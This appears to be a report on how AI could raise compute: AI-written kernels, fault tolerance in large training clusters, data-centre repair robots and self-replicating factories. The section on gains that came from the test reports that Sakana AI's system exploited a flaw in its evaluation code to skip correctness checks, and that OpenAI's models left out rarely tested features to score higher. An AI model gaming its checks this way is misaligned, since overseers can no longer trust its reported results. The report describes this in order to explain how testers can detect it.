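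When the first Jalapeño chips arrived, OpenAI's models worked on a kernel for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each word to the others. Infobae reports that the kernel's performance rose from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical limit in about 40 hours. This 287-fold gain was possible only because the first version barely used the chip, so expert-written code is a better baseline. On selected parts of an open OpenAI model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the experts' versions.

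The whole model speeds up by less than those parts do. If they took 60% of the running time and became 1.65 times as fast, the model would run about 1.3 times as fast. Hardware performance per dollar has historically grown 1.5-fold a year, a rate at which the same improvement would take about eight months. AlphaEvolve's faster routine for training Gemini was a gain of this kind.

Kernel gains are also limited. The attention kernel already runs at 89% of the chip's limit, so it can become at most another 12% faster. New chips and new kinds of model create more room for gains because each needs its own kernels. OpenAI's team used its coding agent to get three models outside the original plan running well on Jalapeño within two months. AI can therefore shorten the time between a chip's first samples and useful service, even though it can't speed up manufacturing.

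### Gains that came from the test

Kernels suit automatic improvement because a program can measure their speed and check their answers, but a faulty check can produce large false gains. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced that its AI had written kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones. Programmers outside the company reran the code and found that some of the kernels didn't work properly. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that in some cases let kernels avoid the check for correct answers, so they could record fast times without doing the work.

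OpenAI found a milder version of the problem when it tested its models on two small processors. The models had to make a processor execute more instructions per second, and any design that gave wrong outputs scored zero. All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing one. But starting from scratch let them leave out features the test programs hardly used, such as counters for monitoring performance, and OpenAI acknowledges that this could explain part of the advantage.

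Tuning a design to its benchmark has a similar effect. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that a processor called Frostbite achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core in tests before manufacture. On the 15 programs that AI had not tuned for it, the figure was 3.83. Testers can catch such problems by using programs and inputs withheld from the optimiser and by keeping the correct answers out of its reach.

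## Field records: how AI hardware fails and corrects itself

A better chip or a faster kernel adds compute only while the hardware works. A training run can use tens of thousands of chips for months, and at that scale something fails every few hours. Records from Meta, Google and the Chinese company ByteDance show that software now handles most of these failures without human help, and that chips in well-run training jobs do useful work more than 90% of the time. Chips that miscalculate without reporting an error are harder to deal with, and engineers can take days to find one.

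### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures 1952, published 1956) that a machine can be far more reliable than its parts. He started with a majority vote.

Suppose three copies of a circuit do the same calculation, each is wrong with probability p, and the machine accepts the answer that at least two of them give. The vote fails if exactly two copies are wrong or if all three are:

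chance of a wrong result = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 1%, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. At 10%, it is wrong 2.8% of the time, and at 50%, voting doesn't help.

The circuit that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails 0.1% of the time, the total error rate in the first example rises from 0.03% to about 0.13%, mostly because of the voting circuit. Von Neumann found that repeated voting can hold errors at a low level only if the voting circuit itself errs less than one time in six. If it errs 8% of the time, for example, the output error rate settles at about 10%. Above one in six, each round adds more errors than it removes, and the output ends up no better than a coin toss.

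To make a circuit more reliable than its parts, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle carrying the same signal. A bundle signals "yes" when at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" when at most 7% are, and extra circuits push it back towards one extreme after every operation. If each part errs 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires fails in about 3% of operations, and one of 10,000 wires fails in a few operations out of ten billion. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which he called impractical for the technology of the time.

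The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. Three chips can all give the same wrong answer if they share a design flaw or overheat because one pump has stopped, and the voting step will then accept that answer.

### How a code finds a flipped bit

Keeping three copies of everything triples the cost. For stored data, an error-correcting code does the same job with much less extra hardware. In the code that Richard Hamming published in 1950, four data bits share a seven-bit word with three check bits. The check bits occupy positions 1, 2 and 4, and each one makes the number of ones in its group even. The data bits 1011 then become the word 0110011. Suppose the bit in position 6 flips from 1 to 0:

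| Check | Positions covered | Bits as stored | Bits after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 (even) | 0, 1, 0, 1 (even) |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 (even) | 1, 1, 0, 1 (odd) |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 (even) | 0, 0, 0, 1 (odd) |

Checks 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6, so the circuit flips bit 6 back. This works for any single error because each position belongs to a different combination of groups. Two errors in one word would point to the wrong bit, so designers usually add one more check bit that detects double errors but can't locate them. A 64-bit word needs eight check bits in all, an overhead of 12.5%.

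Such codes protect data that should stay the same while it is stored in memory or sent over a network. A calculation produces new data from its inputs, so check bits stored with the inputs can't show whether the answer is right. An Amazon study, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, notes that such protection doesn't cover some blocks of a chip.

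### Self-tests, spare circuits and reconfigurable chips

A chip can check its calculating circuits by running problems with known answers. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a built-in tester in the matrix multiplication unit of Ironwood, Google's 2025 TPU. The tester runs in the factory, when the chip arrives in a data centre, and during operation, because chips can develop faults as they age. The matrix unit also has a spare row of circuits, an idea borrowed from memory chips, where a spare row lets the manufacturer use a chip that has a defect.

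Google applies the same principle to whole racks. An Ironwood supercomputer has 9,216 chips in 144 cubes of 64, and the cables between cubes run through optical switches with tiny movable mirrors. When a cube fails, the mirrors connect a spare in its place within milliseconds. Four 2,048-chip jobs together use 128 cubes, which leaves 16 spares.

A rough calculation shows why spares matter. The machine has 2,304 host computers, each controlling four TPUs. If each host worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, all of them would be working at once only 10% of the time. On average, two or three of the 144 cubes would be out of service, far fewer than the 16 spares.

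Reconfigurable chips can route around faults at a finer scale. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a grid of small logic cells, and bits stored on the chip determine what each cell does and how it connects to the others. If a test finds a faulty cell, software can load a configuration that avoids it, as long as enough working cells remain. This flexibility makes an FPGA slower and larger than a chip built for a single task.

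### What interrupted Meta's training runs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs). Training stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops. The other 419 were unexpected and happened about once every three hours. Hardware caused or probably caused about 78% of the unexpected stops.

Individual GPUs were quite reliable, with one unexpected stop per 5.8 years of GPU time. The job stopped often because it used so many GPUs and needed all of them to work at once.

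*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar breakdown for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

| Cause of unexpected stop | Llama 3 | Later job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU's main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | Not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
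| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%), with other numerical errors |
| Other or unknown | 72 (17%) | 188 (28%) |

The Llama 3 paper reports that faulty GPUs caused 30.1% of unexpected stops, but its counts give 35%. That share fell in the later job, after Meta dealt with specific faults and began isolating malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. The overall rate of unexpected stops also fell, from 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers in the Llama 3 run to 2.3 in the later job, assuming eight GPUs per server.

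Only three of the Llama 3 interruptions needed significant work by a person. Automation got the job running again after the rest, though these figures don't cover repairs to the machines. Smaller organisations may have less automation. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a training project in which someone had to resubmit the job by hand after every error.

At the Llama 3 rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour. At the later job's rate it would stop every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues estimate 18 minutes for a cluster of that size. Part of the difference may come from the extra network equipment needed to join several buildings. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another Meta figure, 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every five minutes. Failure rates therefore depend heavily on how a company selects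 and maintains its machines, and simply extrapolating from one cluster to another could give a figure several times too high or too low.

### How often to save

A job can resume after a failure only if it has saved its work in a checkpoint. The checkpoint contains the model's weights and everything else needed to continue exactly where the job left off, including the training method's internal state. *MoFa* (2025) gives the seeds for random numbers as another example. After a failure, the job loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since.

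Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely wastes time on repeated work. Let C be the time one save takes, T the time between saves and M the average time between failures. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so the share of time lost is roughly

C/T + T/(2M)

This is smallest when

T = √(2CM)

a rule that John Young published in 1974. If a save takes one minute and failures come every 186 minutes, as in the Llama 3 run, the best interval is about 19 minutes and the loss is about 10%. If failures come every 30 minutes, the job should save about every 8 minutes and will lose 26%. The minimum loss is √(2C/M), so making saves a hundred times as fast cuts it only tenfold.

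The rule assumes that training stops during a save. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe a system that avoids most of this delay by copying the model's state to other machines when the network is otherwise idle. It saves after every training step and slows training by less than 1%. The copies go to machines outside the original's working group, so removing a whole group never destroys both the original and its copy. When saving takes this little time, most of the remaining lost time comes from finding the fault and restarting.

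### Keeping the rest of the cluster running

Most large training runs are synchronous, meaning all the chips combine their results at every step, so one failed chip holds up the rest. Restarting also takes longer on a bigger cluster. Salpekar and colleagues found that connecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, while connecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. A full restart at the larger size took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves 8 minutes of useful work, or 44% of the time.

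Meta therefore divided the 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. If one group fails, the other 11 continue. The failed group restarts, copies the current state of the model from a healthy one and contributes an update of zero for one step, which brings it level with the others. When Meta deliberately shut down a group, the whole cluster stalled for about three minutes in total instead of ten. In each 18-minute period, it would have 8 minutes at full strength and 7 minutes with 11 of the 12 groups:

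(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

This figure combines one short test with an estimated failure rate, so it is weaker evidence than a record of a long run. Meta also had to use only 256 GPUs to test whether losing and regaining groups harms the finished model. It found no lasting effect.

Google used a similar method in production. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), training continued at about 97% of full speed while a failed group of chips recovered, and each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates a much larger system, with 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year. A chip would fail every 26 seconds, but groups that don't wait for each other would still do useful work 88% of the time.

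ByteDance's system focuses on removing suspect machines quickly. Its monitors detect common GPU faults within about 10 seconds and check the network every 30 seconds. If they identify a bad machine, the system replaces it with a spare that has already passed its tests. Otherwise, it runs diagnostics and then retries the job. If the job still fails, the system restores an earlier version of the training code. Across 19 large jobs, removing a machine solved 33% of failures, retrying solved 23%, and restoring old code solved 9%.

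When a job hangs without an error message, ByteDance's system compares what each machine was doing and removes the whole group that looks abnormal. This can remove eight machines when only one or two are faulty, but idling a few healthy machines wastes less computing time than stalling a cluster of 9,600 GPUs. ByteDance needs few spares because simultaneous failures are rare. For a job on 1,024 machines, four spares are enough 99% of the time.

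| Job | Chips | Useful time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 9,600 | Up to 97% | Three-month run |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | Over 90% | 54 days of a run |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 | 93% | Whole run |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 | 95–97% | Recurring job |
| Meta, 12 groups | 98,000 | 80% | Calculation from one test |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.2 million | 88% | Simulation |

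The table can't show which method is best, because the companies use different hardware and define useful time differently. *FailBench* (2026) notes that no published study had compared recovery methods on the same cluster with the same failures, and proposes a test that does.

Raising a cluster's useful time from 44% to 80% gives 1.8 times as much compute, about as much as a year and a half of hardware progress at the historical rate of 1.5-fold a year. Further gains are limited, since a job that already runs at 97% can gain only another 3%. These gains don't depend much on AI so far, because engineers wrote the rules that these systems follow. But AI agents can help with unusual failures, as Claude did when it traced Anthropic's crashing jobs to a debugging option.

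### Chips that miscalculate silently

All of these methods need a sign that something is wrong, but in silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong result and reports no error. *When the Hardware Lies* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, recounts how Google engineers described the problem in 2021, after finding processor cores that usually worked but failed on particular instructions with particular data. The faulty cores had corrupted encryption keys and damaged database indexes. Meta then studied more than a million processors and found about one faulty device per thousand.

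Meta (2025) still gives that rate, which is much higher than the rate of random errors from cosmic rays. If Meta's rate applied to GPUs, the Llama 3 cluster would have contained about 16 faulty ones. The faults depend on voltage, temperature and the numbers in the calculation, so nobody can test every case, and some appear only after months of use. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), based on ByteDance's GPUs, reports that faulty devices often pass general stress tests but fail on specific training data.

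Training records suggest that silent corruption affects a large run every week or two. Google's *Gemini* (2023) gives that estimate, and Meta's six cases in 54 days average one every nine days. In Meta's later job, seven of about 4,000 servers caused 37 stops through silent corruption and other numerical errors. These figures are minimums because they include only the errors that somebody noticed.

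One bad chip can affect the whole model, since each training step combines results from all the chips. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Engineers worked out which server held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Such investigations took several hours to several days.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) studied smaller errors by deliberately introducing faults while training models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults produced invalid numbers that spread through the model, some caused a brief spike in its error rate, and others pushed the weights permanently off course. Repeating the latest training step whenever the numbers looked suspicious removed most of the harm. But *TrainSDC* (2026) finds that the size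 of the first disturbance is a poor guide to lasting harm, because some large errors fade while others bias every later update. A monitor that looks only for spikes will therefore miss some harmful errors.

The more dependable approach is to do the same calculation twice and compare the results. This works only if healthy hardware gives exactly the same answer each time, so Meta switched off several speed optimisations for its tests. Google repeats any suspicious training step and compares a summary of the results from each chip. Doing everything twice would halve the available compute, so Ironwood repeats a random sample of operations on neighbouring circuits that would otherwise be idle. Jouppi and colleagues report that these checks do not slow the chip and have found defective chips that every other test missed. Sampling is better at finding bad chips than at protecting a particular result.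 If the chip checked 1% of its operations, it would miss 99% of isolated errors but would soon catch a circuit that failed repeatedly.

Finding the bad machine in a large job takes more work. Wan and colleagues report that the chipmaker's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of cases at ByteDance. When the tool misses the fault, the system replays a smaller version of the job on groups of machines, then regroups the machines and replays it again. With 24 machines numbered from 0, for example, the first round might show an error in the group containing 12, 13, 14 and 15, and the second in the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups. The overlapping groups work like the checks in Hamming's code and have the same weakness: if two machines are faulty at once, the system could identify the wrong one. The method also works only if the fault recurs during the replay.

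### Circuits that restore their own function

Some experimental circuits adjust themselves to compensate for damage. In 2013, engineers at Caltech demonstrated this in a power amplifier, which strengthens high-frequency radio signals. Caltech's *Self-Healing Circuits* (2013) describes a chip with sensors that measure temperature, current, voltage and power. A small processor on the chip reads the sensors and changes the amplifier's settings until its output is as close as possible to the target.

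Bowers, Sengupta and colleagues destroyed parts of a power amplifier with a laser, and in less than a second the amplifier found new settings that restored it to nearly ideal performance. *A Fully-Integrated Self-Healing Power Amplifier* reports that healing raised the damaged amplifier's output by up to 4.8 decibels, or about threefold. Healing also corrected for small manufacturing differences across 20 chips. The designers didn't have to predict which of the 100,000 transistors might fail, because the amplifier's processor searches for working settings without diagnosing the fault.

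This kind of self-healing is hard to copy in an AI chip. A few measurements can show whether an amplifier is working correctly, but a processor's correct output is different for every calculation. A self-healing processor would need the correct answers in advance to identify which settings produced them.

Evolved circuits have the same difficulty. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure part of an FPGA to tell two tones apart. The algorithm tested each configuration on the chip itself and found a compact circuit that worked. Some of the cells the circuit needed had no visible connection to the output, and the same configuration worked less well elsewhere on the chip. In principle, the algorithm could run again after a fault and find a new circuit that uses the remaining cells. But testing a tone detector takes only two kinds of input, while a circuit that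 multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs. Large AI systems instead use the simpler methods of testing, sparing and replay.

### When the spares run out

None of these methods replaces a dead part. Caltech's amplifier worked without the transistors that the laser destroyed, but it did not restore them. Google's optical switches take a defective Ironwood chip out of service, but the repair comes later. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that hardware failed at a rate of 2–5% a month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

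If every such failure were permanent and nobody made repairs, a cluster that lost 3% of its remaining machines each month would be down to 69% of its original size after a year and 48% after two. The real decline would be slower, because some machines recover after a restart. Better error correction could only delay the decline, and reversing it would take a technician or a robot that can swap the failed parts.

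## Engineering studies: machines that service and build machines

To run without technicians, a data centre would need robots that can find, remove and replace every part that fails. By late 2026 no company had shown robots doing this. Some companies were using machines to move racks and press power buttons, and were testing others that swap cables under supervision. Robots had also begun to assemble parts of AI servers, but they still missed the manufacturers' targets for speed and reliability. The idea of machines that build more machines is much older, and its main lesson is that a few parts the system can't make can limit the growth of everything else.

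### What technicians do

Data-centre technicians reconnect cables and replace failed drives, memory, circuit boards, power supplies and cooling parts. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023) adds scheduled jobs, such as replacing backup batteries, servers and switches before they fail. The workforce is small for the size of the buildings, at 15 to 300 people for an AI data centre, according to an analysis cited in Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*.

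*Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how technicians at Microsoft repair a network link. Longer links use optical fibre with a transceiver at each end to convert between light and electrical signals. The technician first unplugs the transceiver, waits a few seconds and plugs it back in. This works surprisingly often, because it restarts the device and can improve a corroded contact. If the fault returns, the technician cleans and inspects the transceiver and the end of the fibre. The next steps are to replace the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network card or switch. A repair usually takes days, though technicians finish some urgent ones within hours.

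Repairs can also cause faults. Moving one cable may disturb its neighbours, so operators rarely service hardware that still works, even when doing so might prevent a failure.

### Robots in data centres

Hong and colleagues built two prototypes for the most common network repairs. One has a slim gripper that pushes between cables, grasps a single transceiver and unplugs or reseats it. The other separates the transceiver from its fibre, photographs both, cleans them and puts them back together. It inspects a cable with eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and the whole operation takes a few minutes. If the parts still look dirty, the robot signals for human help.

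The hardest problem was the variety of transceivers. Large data centres use tens of designs, which differ in shape, stiffness and colour at the end a technician grips, and dense cabling hides many transceivers from the cameras. Hong and colleagues recommend redesigning the hardware for robots. They also reject humanoid robots for most of this work, because racks are too tall and too tightly packed even for people.

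One study of data-centre repair robots grades automation from Level 0, where people do everything, to Level 4, where robots do every repair unsupervised. The researchers' own work lay between Level 2, where robots do specialised tasks under supervision, and Level 3, where robots complete whole tasks with little supervision. They considered a fully self-maintaining data centre many years away.

Meta has run the most extensive publicly known trials. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that the company has been testing two-armed robots on cabling in Iowa since June 2025. The robots are slower than human technicians and work under supervision. Bai (2026), in *Meta prova i robot nei data center*, describes a much simpler device that some sites already use, a mechanical finger that presses a computer's power button at an operator's request.

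| Job | Robots' part by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moving racks, tracking inventory | In use at several Meta sites |
| Pressing a power button | In use at some Meta sites |
| Cutting and restoring server power | Trial with a robotic arm |
| Reseating components | Trials at Meta, prototype at Microsoft |
| Swapping network cables | Supervised trial, slower than people |
| Cleaning optical connections | Prototype at Microsoft |
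| Dense cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems | Beyond Meta's robots, by its own internal assessment |
| Laying new fibre | Outside the scope of Microsoft's prototypes |

Both accounts of Meta's trials rely on one investigation by the magazine WIRED, which interviewed current and former workers. One worker guessed that a successful cabling robot could take over up to 80% of the work in some jobs, but the robot doesn't yet work well enough to do so. Meta's inventory robots, which are already in use, struggle with corners, and their greyscale cameras can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

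Even excellent repair robots would add little compute to a data centre that already has technicians. If 3% of machines fail each month and each repair takes three days, only about 0.3% are waiting for repair at any time. Instant repairs could recover no more than that, unless the failed part holds up many others. Hong and colleagues note that one failed network link can take a significant part of an AI cluster offline. Repair robots would help more by letting a company add machines without having to find technicians at the same rate.

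### Data centres that nobody enters

The alternative to repairing machines is to leave the failed ones in place. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 855 servers in a steel cylinder filled with nitrogen and lowered it to the seabed off Orkney in Scotland. Nobody could service them for two years. Six failed, compared with eight of 135 similar servers on land, so the failure rate was about an eighth as high. Microsoft's engineers suspected that the servers underwater did better because nitrogen reduced corrosion and nobody bumped into the equipment. The company has since stopped building undersea data centres.

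The result may not carry over to AI hardware, which runs hotter and fails more often. At a loss of 3% a month, a sealed cluster would deliver only 71% of its potential compute over two years. If sealing also cut that failure rate to an eighth, the cluster would deliver 96%, which might be acceptable for chips that will soon be obsolete. Nobody has published a test of sealing on a large AI cluster.

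Orbital data centres would have the same problem, with launch costs added to every repair visit. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes robots that can repair each other. Fixed arms would mend mobile robots, mobile robots would bring parts to the arms, and people would come only after every other layer had failed. Suppose there are four robots, each works 95% of the time, and any two can do the critical repairs. The chance that fewer than two are working is

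0.05⁴ + 4 × 0.95 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0005

or about four hours a year. The paper itself calls this optimistic, because one software bug, jammed rail or power cut could stop all four. If such shared faults stopped them 1% of the time, critical repairs would be impossible for 88 hours a year, however many robots the installation had.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The production loop has to increase the number of machines, which repair alone cannot do. In the late 1940s von Neumann asked whether a machine could build a complete copy of itself. His answer appeared in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks completed after von Neumann's death.

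Self-reproduction seems to present a logical obstacle. A machine that builds from instructions needs instructions for building itself. If its copy is to reproduce, it needs them too, so the instructions would have to include a description of themselves, which would include another, and so on without end.

Von Neumann avoided this by using the instructions in two ways. His design has a constructor, which builds whatever a set of instructions describes, a copier, which duplicates instructions without interpreting them, and a controller. The instructions describe only these three parts. The controller has the constructor build new versions of all three, then has the copier duplicate the instructions, and gives the duplicate to the new machine. The new machine is then a complete copy that can reproduce itself in the same way. Biologists later discovered that living cells use DNA in the same two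 ways.

The instructions can also describe an extra machine that plays no part in reproduction, such as a tool. If someone improves the description of the tool, every later copy inherits the improvement. Self-reproduction and improvement are therefore compatible. But von Neumann's proof assumes an unlimited supply of finished parts, so it does not cover mining, refining or energy.

### NASA's lunar factory and the arithmetic of closure

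*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, dig up soil, extract metals and other materials, make parts and assemble a second factory within a year. If every factory built another each year, there would be 1,024 after ten years, weighing about 100,000 tonnes in total. Nobody has built the factory.

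The study's central concept was closure, the share of its own parts that a system can make. If c is the closure by mass, each tonne of new machinery needs 1 − c tonnes of imports, so

machinery per imported tonne = 1 / (1 − c)

| Closure | Machinery supported by one imported tonne |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 tonnes |
| 90% | 10 tonnes |
| 96% | 25 tonnes |
| 99% | 100 tonnes |

The last few percentage points matter most. Going from 90% to 99% closure raises the output from the same imports tenfold.

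The NASA team thought 90–96% closure was achievable. The rest would be "vitamin parts" that are light but hard to make, such as precision bearings, instruments and microelectronics. Below full closure, a self-replicating system can keep doubling only if its imports double too. At 96% closure, the first copy of the factory would need 4 tonnes of imports, but the tenth doubling would need more than 2,000. If Earth could send only 4 tonnes a year, the factory would grow by a constant 100 tonnes a year instead of exponentially.

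Mass can also be a misleading measure. Chips weigh very little, so a robot industry could make 99.9% of its own parts by mass and still stop if one foreign chip factory closed. The NASA team therefore considered closure in energy and information as well as matter. A factory may have all the right materials but lack the power or knowledge to use them.

### From ore to a working AI system

Closure in AI hardware is hard to estimate because the supply chain is so long. A rack-sized GB200 NVL72 system has 1.2 million parts, according to NVIDIA's *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories*. The table shows roughly who does the work.

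| Step | Machines' part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Mining quartz and metal ores | Digging and hauling, sometimes without drivers | Planning, maintenance and awkward jobs on site |
| Purifying silicon and cutting wafers | Most of the processing | Supervision and repair |
| Making chips on the wafers | Processing wafers and carrying them between tools | Installing, adjusting and repairing the tools |
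| Making circuit boards | Placing and soldering most components | Changing set-ups and dealing with faults |
| Assembling servers and racks | Some assembly steps | Much of the cabling, handling and testing |
| Building data centres | Some repetitive jobs, such as drilling floors | Most construction work |
| Installing and servicing | Moving racks and simple tasks | Cabling, diagnosis and replacement |

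Chip factories are among the most automated in the world, but they also depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and nobody has written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that every employee in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

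Cotra replies that companies could train AI on that knowledge before it was lost, since automating those jobs would be profitable, or that AI could become good enough at trial and error to rediscover it. Training requires access to factories whose owners guard their methods closely. Rediscovery takes time on real equipment, and because a wafer spends months in production, some mistakes would take months to show up.

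The profit motive is also uncertain. Lee points out that the routine work in chip factories is probably automated already, so replacing the remaining staff would save wages without making a factory much faster. Cotra and the interviewer, Clara Collier, answer that the gain would come from building more factories, because a shortage of trained people makes it hard to expand outside Taiwan. But if the shortage is mainly one of tacit knowledge, robots would not relieve it until AI had learned that knowledge too.

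### Robots that assemble servers and robots

The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used its own robots to assemble new ones since 2001, in a plant that could reportedly run for up to 30 days without supervision. Such plants depend on outside suppliers and on people to set up and maintain the line. They show that final assembly can be automated when the product is stable and suited to automation, but this is only a small part of closure.

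AI servers are harder because their designs change quickly. In October 2026 NVIDIA and Foxconn, which builds many of its servers, published results for robots working on test trays, the units that check GB300 systems before delivery. The robots must pick up a metal power bar, place it and fasten it at 16 points. They must also plug in two large and two small cable connectors with very little room for error. ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* (2026) gives the results:

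| Task | Success rate | Time | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing the power bar | Over 95% | 160 seconds | 99.5% in 124 seconds |
| Plugging in connectors | 90–95% | 40 seconds per cable | 72 seconds for all four |

At 40 seconds each, four cables take 160 seconds, more than twice the target. If the success rate applies to each connector separately, all four go in without a failure only 66–81% of the time. Robots can often retry, but a person has to handle the remaining failures. NVIDIA says the technology isn't ready for mass use, partly because the arms have trouble coordinating.

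Some coverage made the results sound better. Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026) describes an improvement but gives no earlier rate for comparison. World Journal's *Nvidia攜鴻海攻AI 機器人幫大忙 伺服器產線自動化首曝光* lists the target times among the achievements. It also mentions a "100% automated" line for NVIDIA's next racks but doesn't explain which steps that covers. All three reports count as one source because they draw on the account of the companies, which sell both the robots' software and the servers.

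Publicly reported progress has also been slower than planned. Christa reported in *Humanoid Robots are Set to Assemble Nvidia's GB300 Servers in the USA* that Foxconn intended to have humanoid robots making these servers in Houston by the first quarter of 2026. NVIDIA has since described wheeled humanoids fastening screws and handling parts in Foxconn's factories, but gave no success rates.

### ENPIRE: robots that run their own experiments

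*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the human work in training a robot, from resetting the scene to changing the training method. The project, from NVIDIA and two American universities, applies the idea behind Karpathy's autoresearch to physical robots.

People first record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts, and a coding agent uses them to write a program that recognises success. For pin insertion, the program combines camera images, the height of the gripper and the force on it. The agent also writes a routine that puts the objects back for the next attempt, and people assess both programs before making them final. The agent then works alone, reading research papers, changing the training code, running the robot, studying the recordings and trying again.

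The agents developed control programs that succeeded 99% of the time at tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into position, putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a cable tie. They also worked on inserting a graphics card into a motherboard. In the video, the card rocked a little as it went in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals AI robots that taught themselves to install GPUs into motherboards*.

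The 99% figure allows eight retries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on 44% of them would reach 99% within eight. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from a failure is a skill in itself. That is fair, since their robots respond to what went wrong. But speed also matters in a factory, and a failed try can bend a pin.

Physical experiments were also much harder than simulated ones. All three coding agents solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the robot's behaviour vary between trials.

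Adding robots sped up the research, but with diminishing returns. Eight robots were roughly two and a half times as fast as one, cutting the time for block pushing from about five hours to two, and for pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. With more robots, the agents spent more of their time reading each other's work, so each robot stood idle for longer, and language-model token use rose faster than the number of robots.

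Clark, in *Import AI 463*, calls the examples "suggestive at best" and points out that the method suits only tasks that a machine can score and reset. Resetting a leaking cooling system after replacing a seal would be much harder than resetting a box of pins. The code is public, but neither Clark nor Tom's Hardware reports an independent test. ENPIRE is not fully recursive in Zhou and colleagues' sense, because the language models doing the research stayed the same. Notes from pin insertion did help the agents with the graphics card, which is a small step toward recursion.

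### How fast robot production could double

If robots could do all the work of making robots, their numbers could grow exponentially. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson expect this growth to come in stages. AI would first direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with today's physical technology the system of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year. Molecular-scale machines might later copy themselves much faster.

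A simple model shows what a yearly doubling requires. Let T be the robot-years of work needed to make one robot, including its share of the mines, factories and power stations. Let s be the share of robots that work on making robots, and L the average lifetime of a robot in years. Then

yearly growth rate = s/T − 1/L

and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by that rate. With T set at one year for illustration:

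| Share making robots | Lifetime | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All | Unlimited | 8 months |
| All | 5 years | 10 months |
| Half | 5 years | 2.3 years |
| Half | 2 years | No growth |

Durability therefore matters as much as factory speed. This supports Lee's main objection, that a humanoid needing repair after a few days is not a substitute for a human body that works for decades. Cheap repairs would help, but they also take labour.

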